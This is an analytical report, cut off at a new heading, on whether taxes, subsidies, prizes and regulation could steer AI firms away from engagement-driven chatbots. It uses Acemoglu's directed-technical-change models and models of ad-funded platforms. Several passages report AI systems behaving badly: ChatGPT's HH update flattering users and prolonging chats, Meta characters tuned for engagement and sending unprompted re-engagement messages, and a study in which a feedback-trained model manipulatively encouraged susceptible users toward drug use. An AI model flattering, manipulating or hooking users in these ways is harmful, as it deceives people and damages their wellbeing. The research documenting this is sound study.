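# Can policy steer AI development toward safer, less engagement-driven products?

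## What engagement-driven AI is and what it means to steer development

Engagement-driven AI products are chatbots and other AI systems that companies design or train to increase how much people use them, whether or not the extra use benefits the user. Companies measure this engagement by time spent, messages sent or return visits. Companion chatbots, which sustain a personal or emotional relationship with the user, are the clearest example. General assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT can develop some of the same traits.

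Steering AI development means using public policy to change which products companies research and build. Governments have long tried to steer research in other industries, notably energy and medicines, with taxes, subsidies, prizes, purchase commitments and legal rules. Why AI companies build for engagement partly determines whether the same tools could move them toward safer products that depend less on holding attention.

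### Assistants and companions

Someone who asks a chatbot to convert a recipe from cups to grams wants to get the answer and start cooking. A good assistant is finished in twenty seconds. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) contrasts general assistants, whose sessions close after the answer, with companions, which keep a persistent character, remember earlier conversations and continue the relationship.

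Engineers at Meta make a similar distinction in *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the company developed the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They write that most assistants are built to be an "omnipotent oracle", whereas social chatbots are built for engaging, human-like conversation. The two aims conflict to some degree. An early version of Meta's social model scored lower than the general model from which Meta had trained it: 50.5% against 68.0% on a test of hard mathematics problems, and 66.6% against 86.0% on one of two programming tests.

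A product can also drift from one type to the other. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, found that a series of updates in early 2025 raised use of ChatGPT and also made it act like a friend and confidant, although it was not launched as a companion product.

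### How a product comes to be engagement-driven

One way AI products become engagement-driven is through the metrics a company tracks. In early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience-measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. The head of ChatGPT told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was "controversial at the time". By April 2025 the rate at which users returned had become an important measure. That month the company ran an A/B test, which compares the behaviour of users given a new version of a product with that of users who keep the old one. Users preferred a candidate version that staff called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone objected that HH flattered users and was too eager to keep the conversation going. OpenAI released it anyway, then withdrew it within days after loud complaints.

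Meta's measures are more explicit. Nie and colleagues divide the test week into periods and define engagement breadth as the share of periods in which a user engaged, averaged over all users. If the periods are days, someone who chats on three days out of seven counts as 3/7. Engagement depth is total engagement divided by the number of users who engaged at all, so a model that drove away only its lightest users would raise depth while lowering breadth. Neither formula measures whether users were better off. Seven of the eight models that Meta deployed after the public launch in July 2024 raised both figures in week-long A/B tests, the best by 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth.

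Developers can then train the model to increase this measure. A week of usage figures is too coarse to show which replies were good, so Meta's engineers trained separate reward models to score individual replies. The main one learned from paid annotators who picked the more engaging of two replies. Others predicted what real users would do next, such as whether they would write again within ten minutes or give a thumbs up. The engineers generated several candidate replies to a message, kept the highest-scoring one if it passed a threshold, and trained the chat model on the replies they kept. They then used reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring replies more likely. The team checked the results by measuring engagement in a live test. Version 12 scored very well on the reward model, but depth fell by 2.9% in the live test, and the team treated this loss of engagement as a failure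 and changed its methods.

A company need not intend any of this. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative patterns in AI conversations, lists training, prompting and personalisation among the ways they can arise without an explicit design goal. OpenAI's account of the HH update, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), fits that description. The company said it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. It believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

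Training a model on user approval can produce targeted manipulation as well as flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on ratings from users simulated by another language model. In one setting, the users described a temptation such as drug use, and some, who had been given traits such as gullibility, rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were of this susceptible type, the model learned to encourage them while giving the others proper advice. Because the users and their traits were simulated, the experiment shows that such manipulation is possible but does not estimate how often it happens in products on the market.

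Some engagement comes from features around the model. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) reviews research finding that targeted follow-up questions increase engagement and what people disclose, although longer conversations are not necessarily better. Meta's characters can send unrequested pictures, and the version that introduced this feature, together with other improvements, raised breadth by a further 2.1%. Meta has also tested characters that message users first. Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages* quotes training guidelines that give the purpose as "re-engagement and user retention", and The Decoder's *Meta tests chatbots with proactive messaging to boost retention* explains that the messages can draw on memory of past chats. Memory is also useful to an assistant, though OpenAI found that it worsened sycophancy in some cases but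 had no evidence that it did so broadly.

The way a product earns money gives the company a reason to want all this. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta would use conversations with its AI to target advertisements, while keeping advertisements out of the chats themselves. A longer chat is then worth more because it yields more data. A flat monthly subscription, by contrast, rewards a company for keeping the customer, but every extra reply uses computing power and brings in no revenue. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that less time in the product is often "a sign it worked", announces reminders to take breaks, and adds that the company tracks daily, weekly and monthly returns and hopes satisfied users will subscribe. Two months later, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, a memo to staff set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI has since brought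 advertising into ChatGPT as well, which gives it a second financial motive alongside subscriptions.

### Safer and less engagement-driven are different goals

Here, a safer product is one less likely to cause serious harm to its users or anyone else. A less engagement-driven product is one whose maker puts less effort into increasing use for its own sake. The goals overlap where the pursuit of engagement harms users, as when a chatbot validates a delusion. But some risks don't depend on engagement. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would be dangerous even if it had only a dozen users and its maker didn't try to keep them. OpenAI tests for that risk separately from its checks on tone and personality.

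The opposite case is a heavily used product that does its users good. The team behind Ash, a mental-health chatbot, tunes it for next-day retention, the share of users who return the day after. *SAGE* (2026), which describes the tuning, defends this choice by reporting that people who engaged more with Ash also improved more on the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire. This is an association, and people who are already recovering may find it easier to keep using an app. But Ash is engagement-driven by the definition above, so a policy that punished all engagement would affect it too. The team also chose retention because software logs it automatically, while clinical questionnaires are a burden that many users abandon. Retention is likewise easier to measure for companies with no clinical purpose.

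Long use alone is poor evidence of benefit. Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026) studied conversations of people who reported psychological harm from chatbots in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation ran more than twice as long on average. How much length indicates also depends on the purpose of the conversation. *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025) treats length as a reasonable indicator for small talk, but for emotional support it prefers signs such as recognition of the problem.

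The engagement hook is a narrower target than total use. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as any tactic that prolongs a conversation, encourages return visits or fosters emotional dependency beyond what the user asked for. This definition allows long conversations that the user wants. The rule against engagement hooks is one of nine in the paper's test of chatbot conduct, which also covers flattery, claims to human feelings and failure to disclose being an AI.

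### The rate and the direction of innovation

Economists distinguish the rate of innovation, which is how much research an economy does, from its direction, which is the kinds of technology that research goes into. Suppose a company has 100 researchers, with 80 working on AI companions and 20 on tutoring software. If a general research tax credit lets the company hire another 100 in the same proportions, the rate doubles and the direction stays the same. Moving 30 researchers from companions to tutoring changes the direction but not the rate.

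The economist Daron Acemoglu argues that policy has focused too much on the rate of innovation. In a conversation at the Harvard Kennedy School, which Tony Ditta summarised, he gave two reasons why markets may push technology in a poor direction. The first is path dependence, in which past research in a field makes further research there easier, so an early lead persists even if another technology would serve people better. The second is externalities, which are costs or benefits of a product that its price does not reflect. His example was social media platforms, which invest in technology that keeps children engaged because they earn advertising revenue from it and do not pay for the harm to the children's wellbeing.

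A policy aimed at engagement might produce any of three outcomes:

- A company removes a feature. OpenAI withdrew HH, and in March 2026 it cut back on teasers such as "you'll never believe" at the end of replies, according to a summary of its release notes by the news site Particle.news.
- A company withholds a product from some users. In late 2025 OpenAI planned to verify ages and give teenagers a more restrictive model.
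- A company, or the industry as a whole, moves research effort to a different kind of product.

Redirection in the economists' sense requires a shift in research effort. Removing a feature may protect users sooner and more surely, and may be what matters to a parent, but it can leave a company's research programme unchanged. After the HH episode, OpenAI did real safety work by adding tests for sycophancy and releasing a less validating model, but it kept pursuing daily users with the same product.

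An AI product's conduct can also change a great deal with no visible policy behind it. Huang and colleagues tested 26 models and found that the share of their checks that xAI's Grok failed fell from 67.3% to 13.8% in 19 months. The scores don't show why xAI made the change or whether it reassigned any researchers to do it. OpenAI had a commercial reason to drop the teasers, because users had complained and some said they had stopped using ChatGPT. Evidence that a policy steered development therefore has to show that research effort moved from one kind of product to another, and that it would not have moved without the policy.

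### The instruments

Policymakers can try to bring about such a move in several ways.

- A tax raises the cost of a product or activity. Economists recommend setting it equal to the harm that the price leaves out, which requires a reasonable estimate of that harm in money.
- A subsidy lowers the cost of a product, or adds to what its maker earns, so that companies find it worth supplying more of it.
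- A grant pays for research before there is any result, and the researchers keep the money if the project fails.
- An inducement prize is a reward, announced in advance, for the first or best solution to a stated problem.
- A purchase commitment is a promise to buy. Its strictest form, the advance market commitment, binds the funder to buy or subsidise a product that meets a specification, before that product exists or anyone makes it at scale.
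- A mission-oriented programme organises research funding, purchasing and coordination around one stated public goal.
- Regulation requires or forbids particular conduct, as New York's law on AI companions does.
- Liability lets people who suffer harm recover money from the company in court, and the prospect of paying may change what the company builds.

Grants are push funding, which pays for research before there are any results. Prizes and purchase commitments are pull funding, which is promised in advance but paid only when a specified result is delivered. With push funding, the public bears the risk of failure. Pull funding shifts that risk to the developer, but the funder must be able to define success beforehand and check it afterwards. That is difficult for a chatbot meant to leave people better off because, as the Ash team found, wellbeing is harder to measure than return visits.

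Acemoglu would combine policy instruments. Taxes and subsidies adjust behaviour only at the margin, so he argues that strict rules are necessary if social media does grave harm to children. He also wants the public to have a say in which direction AI development should take, and wants support to reach new firms, since tax breaks and some subsidies mainly benefit established ones.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

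Economic theory works out what follows from stated assumptions. A model can show under what conditions a temporary subsidy would have a lasting effect or a tax would backfire, including for policies no government has tried. It cannot establish that those conditions hold in the AI industry, and the size of any effect depends on quantities that researchers have to measure.

Experiments are best at showing cause and effect. Because Meta randomly assigned users to the old or new model, any difference in use larger than chance would produce must come from the model. The same method can test whether a design leaves people lonelier or better informed. However, most such trials are short, and their subjects are users rather than companies. A government can learn from them that a feature harms people, but not how a company would redeploy its engineers if a tax made the feature unprofitable.

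To study whether a change in prices or policy redirects innovation, economists measure firms' patents, clinical trials or research spending before and after the change. They then use statistics to compare firms that the change affected strongly with firms it affected little. These studies come closest to observing redirection itself, but the two groups of firms may differ in other ways. Patents are also an imperfect sign of effort, and many software advances never become patents.

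The records of past programmes show details that statistics tend to miss, such as how officials wrote the specification, who took part and whether the product arrived. But there is usually no similar unfunded programme to compare with, so a success might have happened anyway. People also remember famous programmes better than failed ones.

Most of the statistical work and the programme records concern industries other than AI. A patent study may link fuel prices to engine research, and an experiment may link a chatbot's design to its users' wellbeing. Using both to forecast the effects of AI policy also requires assuming that AI companies respond to expected profit much as carmakers and drug companies have.

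## A model of how profit sets the direction of innovation

In the economic theory of directed technical change, expected profit determines which kinds of products get research effort, because companies and scientists work on whatever they expect to pay best. A government that wants to redirect research therefore has to change what the research pays, and the theory can be used to work out how large that change should be.

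### From Hicks to Acemoglu

The economist John Hicks argued in 1932 that when labour or another input becomes expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Economists in the 1960s tried to build this idea into models of growth. According to Acemoglu's *Distorted Innovation* (2023), they relied on ad hoc rules for the direction of technology, and their results depended heavily on which rules they chose.

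From 1998, Acemoglu and others replaced those rules with research done for profit. They wanted to explain why recent industrial technologies had favoured educated workers, and why this tendency may have accelerated in the 1980s. Acemoglu argued that growth in the number of educated workers had enlarged the market for the machines they use. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) applied the same framework to other periods, including the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, when new technologies favoured unskilled workers.

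The slides for Acemoglu's MIT course *14.452 Economic Growth* (2024) explain the theory with two forces. The price effect draws research toward technologies that make higher-priced products, which tend to be scarcer. The market size effect draws research toward technologies that more people use. The two effects can work in opposite directions, and which is stronger depends on how readily buyers switch between the products.

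### How scientists choose between two fields

*Distorted Innovation* contains a version of the model with two technologies. Acemoglu's examples include preventive and curative medicine, but the same reasoning applies if technology 1 is tutoring software and technology 2 is engagement-driven companion chatbots. The model measures how advanced each technology is by the number of products scientists have invented in it. The technology ratio, n, is the number for technology 2 divided by the number for technology 1, so a higher n means that companion chatbots are more advanced relative to tutoring software.

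There is a fixed number of scientists, and each works in one field. A scientist who invents a product owns the monopoly on it. Expected pay in a field is therefore the number of products a scientist can expect to invent there, multiplied by the profit on each. Several things affect that pay:

- **Market size.** A product with more users brings in more profit.
- **Input prices.** If companions need an input that becomes more expensive, such as computing power, they become less profitable to make.
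- **Markups.** A markup, µ, is how far the price stands above the cost of making one more unit. A product that costs $1 to supply and sells for $1.50 has a markup of 0.5.
- **Crowding.** As a field advances, it supplies more and its prices fall, which lowers the profit on each invention. The fall is gentle if buyers readily switch to the field that has become cheaper. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this readiness. (Strictly, σ applies to the workers who use the two technologies, but it is above 1 exactly when the corresponding figure for the products is.)
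- **Path dependence.** The parameter δ measures how strongly past research in a field helps later research there. At δ = 0, a lead in one field gives its scientists no advantage over those in the other. At δ = 1, all the accumulated knowledge in a field helps only that field.

Scientists move to the better-paid field until pay is equal. If K stands for the combined effect of market size, input prices, markups and the basic difficulty of research, then pay in field 2 relative to field 1 is

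K × n^δ × n^(−1/σ).

The middle term is path dependence, which rewards a lead, and the last is crowding, which penalises it. Setting the whole expression equal to 1 and solving for n gives the market's technology ratio:

n = K^(σ/(1−δσ)).

The exponent determines how strongly research responds to changes in profitability. With Acemoglu's estimates for health care, σ = 1.10 and δ = 0.07, the exponent is about 1.2, so a 1% rise in K raises the ratio by about 1.2%. With his estimates for energy, σ = 2.73 and δ = 0.19, it is about 5.7, so the same rise in K has nearly five times the effect.

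Substitution also determines the direction of research when an input becomes more expensive. If σ is above 1, a tax on an input that only companions need will push research toward tutoring software, because buyers switch away from companions as their price rises. If σ is below 1, the tax backfires because buyers still want companions, so their price rises sharply and inventing better ones becomes more profitable. Acemoglu finds signs of this second case in farming. After the Dust Bowl of the 1930s damaged soils in the American Midwest, agricultural innovation shifted toward the crops that had suffered most.

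### When one field takes all the research

The solution for n makes sense only if δσ is less than 1. If σ = 2.73 and δ = 0.19, as before, and the companion field's lead doubles, crowding cuts the profit on each companion product by 22% relative to tutoring. Path dependence makes companion researchers 14% more productive relative to tutoring researchers. Together, these changes reduce relative pay in the companion field by about 11%, so scientists move back to tutoring and the lead shrinks.

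If δ is 0.5 instead, δσ is about 1.37. Doubling the lead then makes companion researchers 41% more productive, which more than offsets the lower profit per product, and their relative pay rises by about 10%. More scientists join them, the lead grows, and working on companions becomes still more attractive. Acemoglu shows that this leads to lock-in, where from almost any starting point the economy ends up advancing only one of the two technologies, and an early lead can decide which.

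When δσ is above 1, the best arrangement in the model also puts every scientist in a single field, but the market may not pick the better field. A small policy at the start could then matter more than a large one later.

### How far the market can be from the best choice

Scientists choose a field by its profits, not by its value to society. To compare the two, Acemoglu imagines a planner who can assign scientists to fields but cannot change prices, perhaps because politics rules out taxes on harmful products. The technology ratio the planner would choose, divided by the market's ratio, is

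**n(best) / n(market) = [ (µ2/µ1)^(−1) × (1+µ2)/(1+µ1) × (1−τ2)/(1−τ1) ]^(σ/(1−δσ)).**

A result of 1 means that the market gets the direction right. Below 1, the market puts too much research into technology 2.

The first two terms in the brackets compare profit margins. A product with markup µ sells for 1 + µ times its cost, so profit makes up µ/(1+µ) of each sale. If companion makers keep 60 cents of each dollar of sales as profit and tutoring companies keep 30, scientists have twice the incentive to serve a dollar of demand for companions, although the buyers' dollars are worth the same. Too much research then goes into companions, even if they harm no one.

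The third term covers externalities. τ is the unpriced harm from improving a technology, as a share of what the improvement adds to the value of output. If τ2 = 0.10, unpriced harm cancels a tenth of the apparent gain from a better companion. A technology with unpriced benefits has a negative τ.

The same exponent governs how the market itself responds to profit. When substitution is easy and path dependence is strong, small differences in margins or harms move research far from the socially optimal direction. Acemoglu cautions that the formula is more reliable for small distortions than for large ones, because it holds τ fixed even though τ depends partly on prices, which change as research moves.

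### Estimates for automation, health care and energy

Acemoglu used data from three areas to estimate σ and δ. He estimated δ by measuring whether places or companies with many past patents or articles in a field kept producing new ones there. He estimated σ by measuring how far research shifted in the long run when something outside the researchers' control changed a field's profitability. He then combined these values with estimates of harms and markups. Ranges in the table cover results from five-year and ten-year data.

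| Area | Technology with too much research | Reason | σ | δ | Best ratio ÷ market ratio | Welfare loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | Automation | Workers' losses | 1.69–1.85 | 0.23–0.24 | 0.79–0.82 | About 1% |
| Health care | Curative medicine | Higher markups | 1.10–1.14 | 0.00–0.07 | 0.43–0.45 | 5–6% |
| Energy | Fossil-fuel technology | US climate damage | 2.53–2.73 | 0.14–0.19 | 0.44–0.57 | 2–3% |

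For automation, the outside change was ageing, which leaves fewer people to do manual work and so raises demand for machines that replace them. Across 66 countries, 1% more ageing was associated with a shift of about 1.14% toward automation patents in the long run. The estimate of harm comes from earlier research, which found that people who lose their jobs later earn about 15% less. Acemoglu treats this as a cost that companies ignore when they automate, which gives τ2 = 0.07. If the wage loss is half as large, the ratio rises to about 0.9 and the welfare loss falls to 0.2%. The result also varies with the statistical method and sample. In one version, limited to the mostly rich countries of the OECD, the ratio is 0.34.

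The health care result rests on markups alone. From the accounts of listed American companies, Acemoglu estimated a markup of 0.46 for preventive technologies and 1.70 for curative ones. Makers of preventive products therefore keep about 32 cents of each dollar of sales and makers of curative products about 63 cents, which makes the bracket in the formula almost exactly one half. He had no detailed data separating preventive from curative research, so he estimated σ and δ from how the number of medical articles on each of 279 diseases responded to the burden of that disease. The calculation assumes that research moves between prevention and cure as it does between diseases. The 5% to 6% loss is a share of health care consumption, not of the whole economy.

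In another version of the health calculation, Acemoglu set markups aside and compared how many quality-adjusted life years, a measure that combines length of life with health, patients gained per dollar spent on 71 medical technologies. Preventive technologies gave about 60% more than curative ones. He treated the curative technologies' shortfall as an externality of 0.37, which put the best ratio of curative to preventive technology at about 0.58 of the market's and the welfare loss at 17% to 18%. For AI, the same approach could count harm to a product's users as well as to bystanders, if researchers could measure each product's benefit.

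The energy estimates use data from a study of car companies' patents and fuel prices, and they depend heavily on whose losses count. Acemoglu started from a worldwide cost of $185 per tonne of carbon dioxide and attributed 14%, about $26, to the United States. Counting only the American share gives τ2 = 0.13 and the figures in the table. If worldwide damage is counted instead, τ2 rises to 0.94 and the planner would nearly end research on fossil-fuel technology. The ten-year result is less certain than the five-year one because the estimated response to fuel prices is only about 1.6 times its standard error, too imprecise to rule out no response.

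Acemoglu writes that readers should interpret all these results "with ample caution", mainly because the figures for markups and externalities are so uncertain. He assumed equal markups for automation and energy, and he offers the calculations as a reason for further research. He also accepts that governments might direct research worse than the market does. Estimates of the market's error can't settle whether they would.

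### A hypothetical case for AI products

Nobody has measured σ, δ, µ or τ for AI products, but we can still use the formula to see which of them matter most. Suppose that engagement-driven companions and tutoring software have equal markups, that tutoring software has no externality (τ1 = 0), and that companions have τ2 = 0.10. If good is measured by benefit to users, as in the second health calculation, a dollar spent on tutoring software would do about 11% more good than one spent on companions.

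The markup terms cancel, leaving 0.90 in the brackets. With the health care parameters (σ = 1.10, δ = 0.07), the best technology ratio is about 0.88 times the market ratio. With the energy parameters (σ = 2.73, δ = 0.19), it is about 0.55 times the market ratio. The harm is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how readily users switch between the products and how strongly past research favours more research of the same kind.

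These ratios compare the state of the technologies, and the share of researchers who would have to move is smaller. Suppose the market has 80 of every 100 researchers working on companions and 20 on tutoring. In the model, the best division is about 78 to 22 with the health care parameters and 71 to 29 with the energy parameters. Moving two researchers in a hundred might not justify much government effort, especially if the policy is costly, but there is a stronger case for moving nine.

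Changing the profit margins can change the answer more than the choice of parameters does. Suppose that companion makers keep 60 cents of each dollar of sales and tutoring companies keep 50. The bracket falls from 0.90 to 0.75, and the best ratio becomes 0.71 of the market's with the health care parameters and 0.20 with the energy ones. If the two margins are swapped, the bracket is 1.08, and the market does too little research on companions, despite the harm they cause. So in this model, evidence that a product harms its users doesn't show that it attracts too much research unless profit margins are compared too.

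There are reasons to expect either high or low values of σ and δ. A lonely person is unlikely to accept a tutoring program in place of a companion, which suggests a low σ. The same person might readily accept a companion that did not try to prolong the conversation, so σ would be higher if technology 1 were companions of that kind. As for path dependence, any improvement to the general model behind Meta's social chatbot can help many other products, which lowers δ. But Meta's records of which replies keep people chatting mainly help it build more products that do the same, which raises δ.

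### When a temporary subsidy has a lasting effect

Steering innovation would cost a government far less if it could pay for a few years and then stop. In *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012), Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues studied when that would work. In their model, producers can use a clean input, such as renewable energy, or a dirty one, such as fossil fuel. Scientists choose which technology to improve, and the dirty one starts out more advanced.

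In the model, each successful scientist improves an existing machine by a fixed percentage, so improving an advanced machine is worth more than improving a backward one. If clean and dirty inputs are substitutes, every scientist works on the dirty technology, because it starts out more advanced and is therefore more profitable to improve. Its lead then grows every year, and without intervention the environment eventually collapses.

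A large enough subsidy moves all scientists from dirty to clean technology, which gradually catches up. Once clean technology is far enough ahead, working on it is more profitable even without the subsidy, as working on dirty technology used to be. The government can then end the subsidy, and scientists will keep working on clean technology.

The subsidy permanently redirects research whenever the two inputs are substitutes, but it averts the environmental disaster only if they are close enough substitutes. Under the paper's assumption about machines' share of income, the elasticity of substitution between the inputs has to be at least 1.5. Below that, economic growth raises demand for both inputs, so use of the dirty input keeps growing even after research on it has stopped, and the government has to intervene permanently.

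Acemoglu and colleagues recommend combining the research subsidy with a carbon tax. The tax reduces pollution now, while the subsidy changes what people will be able to produce later. A tax alone can redirect research, but it has to be much higher (initially 40 times higher in one of their simulations), which makes people poorer in the meantime. When the inputs are close substitutes and people give enough weight to the future, both the tax and the subsidy can eventually end.

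A temporary policy can still last a very long time. With an elasticity of 10, clean inputs made up 90% of production after 30 years, and the carbon tax stayed low and soon ended. With an elasticity of 3 and a discount rate of 1.5% a year, which gives less weight to the distant future, the best policy switched research to clean technology only around year 50, and the carbon tax kept rising for more than 185 years.

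Delay makes the switch to clean technology more costly because the dirty technology keeps improving. In the simulations, either technology advances by 2% a year when all the scientists work on it, so each year of waiting adds about a year to the time clean technology needs to catch up. Economic growth is slower while it does. With an elasticity of 10 and a discount rate of 0.1%, a ten-year delay and the additional environmental damage it caused cost as much as a permanent 8.5% cut in consumption. Delay costs more when the technologies are close substitutes, because progress on the dirty technology in the meantime is of little use after the switch.

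The required size of the subsidy is less certain than its effect. Wiskich (2019), in *A comment on innovation in The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, points out that the model can have more than one equilibrium, since the best field for one scientist may depend on which fields the others choose. The model gives no reason for choosing among these equilibria. Wiskich offers a rationale for one of them, but that equilibrium gives only a lower bound on the subsidy or tax required.

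Whether a temporary policy would work for AI depends on δσ. When δσ is above 1, the economy can lock in to either technology, and a temporary subsidy works by moving it from one locked-in state to the other. The 2012 model meets this condition whenever the technologies are substitutes, because it has the strongest possible path dependence, equivalent to δ = 1. But Acemoglu's main estimates from 2023 put δσ between 0 and 0.53, a range in which the market has a single resting point and returns to it after any disturbance. A three-year subsidy for tutoring software would attract researchers, but they would gradually return to their earlier work after it ended. To keep them there, the government would have to maintain the subsidy or make companions permanently less profitable with a tax or a legal rule.

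Whether a subsidy can eventually end also depends on the kind of research it funds. Acemoglu and colleagues considered a case in which scientists can make the existing technology either more productive or less polluting, but have no clean alternative to replace it. Subsidies could still avert disaster, but they had to be permanent and slowed growth. A grant to make companion chatbots less manipulative resembles this case, because the product stays the same and its maker still profits from engagement. A grant for a different product that users might come to prefer is more likely to become unnecessary.

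### What the model assumes

Both papers assume a fixed number of scientists, so every researcher who joins one field has to leave the other, and policy can change the direction of research but not its total amount. AI companies, however, can recruit from other industries or buy more computing power, so a subsidy for tutoring software might expand tutoring research without taking anyone away from work on companions. Acemoglu notes that letting the number of scientists vary with their pay would be straightforward, but he does not do so.

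The two technologies are also separate in the model, with every product belonging to one or the other. This is reasonable for petrol engines and electric motors, but harder to apply to ChatGPT, which can teach algebra and flatter the student in the same conversation. *The Directions of Technical Change* (Koren, Bárány and Wohak, 2026) models AI tools as differing along many dimensions, one for each kind of task. It explains which workers adopt a given tool, but leaves open how market incentives shape the tools that companies build. A model of engagement would have to explain this, perhaps by treating flattery, memory and accuracy as separate dimensions that a company can improve in any combination.

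*Distorted Innovation* assumes that harm depends on how advanced a technology is, not on how much people use it. Acemoglu made this assumption to keep the mathematics simple. The harm from a companion chatbot probably depends on who uses it and for how long, so a rule that kept children away could reduce τ without shifting any researchers to other technologies. The model also has one representative household, so a small loss spread over everyone counts the same as a severe loss to a few people.

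Profit is the only motive in the model, although Acemoglu acknowledges that scientists also follow fashion and seek reputation. He suggests that AI researchers' ambition to match human abilities has drawn too much effort into automation. If prestige rather than pay kept people working on human-like companions, a tax on companions would shift fewer researchers to other work than the formula implies.

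Finally, companies in the model charge for their products, and the price buyers pay indicates how much they value them. But many people use chatbots for free while advertisers provide the revenue. The markup on a free product has no obvious meaning, and the company's profit depends on how much attention it can sell.

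## Models of advertising-funded products and the proposed tax on digital advertising

A company that sells its users' attention to advertisers can earn more when users stay longer. Suppose a free chatbot earns 3 cents from ads for every 20 messages a user sends, and answering them costs 2 cents in computing power. Another 20 messages then add a cent of profit. If the chatbot charged a flat monthly fee and carried no ads, those messages would still cost 2 cents to answer but add no revenue. Some economists therefore want to tax digital advertising heavily enough to push companies toward subscriptions.

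Subscription companies can also want heavy use, since people tend to cancel services they don't use. Conversations also supply training data for the next model. Investors watch the number of active users, so a company that needs their money has a reason to increase that number.

Advertising also does not always reward harmful content. The 2021 paper *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology* models a platform that wants as many users as possible because advertisers pay to reach them. The platform has a reason to remove extreme posts only if the moderate users this attracts outnumber the users it drives away.

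### Advertising to people who misread it

Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2025), in *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare*, examine when a platform would choose advertising over subscriptions and who loses if it does. In their model, a platform offers entertainment and shows ads for one company's product, which suits only some users. Anyone who sees the ad gets a good or bad impression of the product, and sometimes the impression is good even though the product doesn't suit them. Sophisticated users know how often this happens, while naive users underestimate it, perhaps because they don't realise how closely advertisers tailor ads to them.

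In the paper's numerical example, the product suits half of all users. The ad makes a good impression on 70% of the people the product suits and 30% of the people it doesn't. Sophisticated users put the chance that the product suits them at 70% after a good impression and 30% after a bad one. Equal numbers get each impression, so their average estimate stays at 50%. Naive users think that an unsuitable product never makes a good impression. Their estimate rises to 100% after a good impression and falls to about 23% after a bad one, for an average of about 62%.

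Purchases in the model rise in proportion to these beliefs. Ads therefore don't change how much sophisticated users buy in total, but they increase how much naive users buy. The seller raises its price, and the platform collects the seller's extra profit as payment for the ads. The platform keeps adding ads until naive users are barely willing to stay. By then the sophisticated users have left, because they find the ads less useful.

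As a simplified example, suppose a platform has 100 users, 60 naive and 40 sophisticated, and each would pay $5 a month for the service without ads. Subscriptions would bring in $500 a month. If the platform can offer only one plan, the sophisticated users will leave if it chooses advertising, so ads must earn more than $8.33 a month from each naive user to bring in more than subscriptions would. If it can offer both plans, the sophisticated users pay their $5 and ads only have to earn more than $5 from each naive user. An ad-free option therefore makes it easier for advertising to become profitable.

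In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, naive and sophisticated users both end up worse off than if the platform did not exist. Naive users buy too much of a product that may not suit them, and sophisticated users pay a higher price for it even if they never see an ad. Competition doesn't solve the problem, because ads give people different impressions of identical products and so let each seller charge more. When the platform can also choose how persuasive its ads are, it has a stronger incentive to target naive users.

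The best policy in the model still allows some advertising, because ads carry real information. It uses taxes and subsidies that vary with the amount of advertising, but a simple tax on ad revenue can also leave consumers better off. In the example with two plans, if a naive user brings in $9 of ad revenue, a 50% tax would leave the platform $4.50, so it would switch that user to the $5 subscription. If the user brought in $12, the platform would keep $6 and continue advertising.

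The model fixes the time each user spends on the platform, so it explains why a platform might fill that time with too many ads, but not why it would try to make people stay longer. Acemoglu and colleagues also say the model is less suited to search services, where people mainly want an answer and have no choice of plan. ChatGPT has several plans, but many people use it much like a search engine.

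### Mistaking use for benefit

A platform might keep people too long for reasons other than advertising. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) assume a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy, and show that it can still harm them if it measures their happiness by how much they use it. They compare the platform to a party host who sees guests finish a bowl of crisps and refills it, although the guests were hoping someone would take it away.

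Each user in their model has an impulsive self and a considered self, and only the considered self's preferences count as the user's real interests. The user looks at a series of posts or videos. After each one, there is a probability q that the considered self would still benefit from another. There is also a probability p that the impulsive self takes over and moves to the next item regardless. The user leaves only when the considered self has had enough and the impulsive self is not in control. On average, a session lasts

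1/(1−q) + p/(1−p) items.

The first term counts the items that benefit the user, and the second counts those that the user sees only out of impulse.

Suppose that q is 0.9, so a user benefits from ten items on average. Each is worth 1.5, and the time it takes would be worth 1 elsewhere. If p is 0.5, the average session has one extra item, and the user's net gain is 15 − 11 = 4. If the platform finds content that raises p to 0.8, sessions lengthen to 14 items and the gain falls to 1. At 0.85 the gain becomes negative, and the considered self stops visiting altogether. The model can thus explain why a heavy user might suddenly delete an account.

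The platform could also reach 14 items by offering better content. If users benefited from 13 items instead of 10 and p stayed at 0.5, the gain would be 5.5. An A/B test that measured only session length would give the same result for both changes, although one makes users worse off and the other makes them better off.

If Kleinberg and colleagues are right, a company could give up advertising and still build products that people regret using. To avoid this, it would need evidence other than engagement about which content people value on reflection. The model treats content as a stream of separate items, each with a fixed chance of triggering an impulse, which fits a video feed better than a conversation. A chatbot can adapt each reply to what the user just wrote, so that chance might rise as it learns what keeps that person talking.

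### Advertising in ChatGPT

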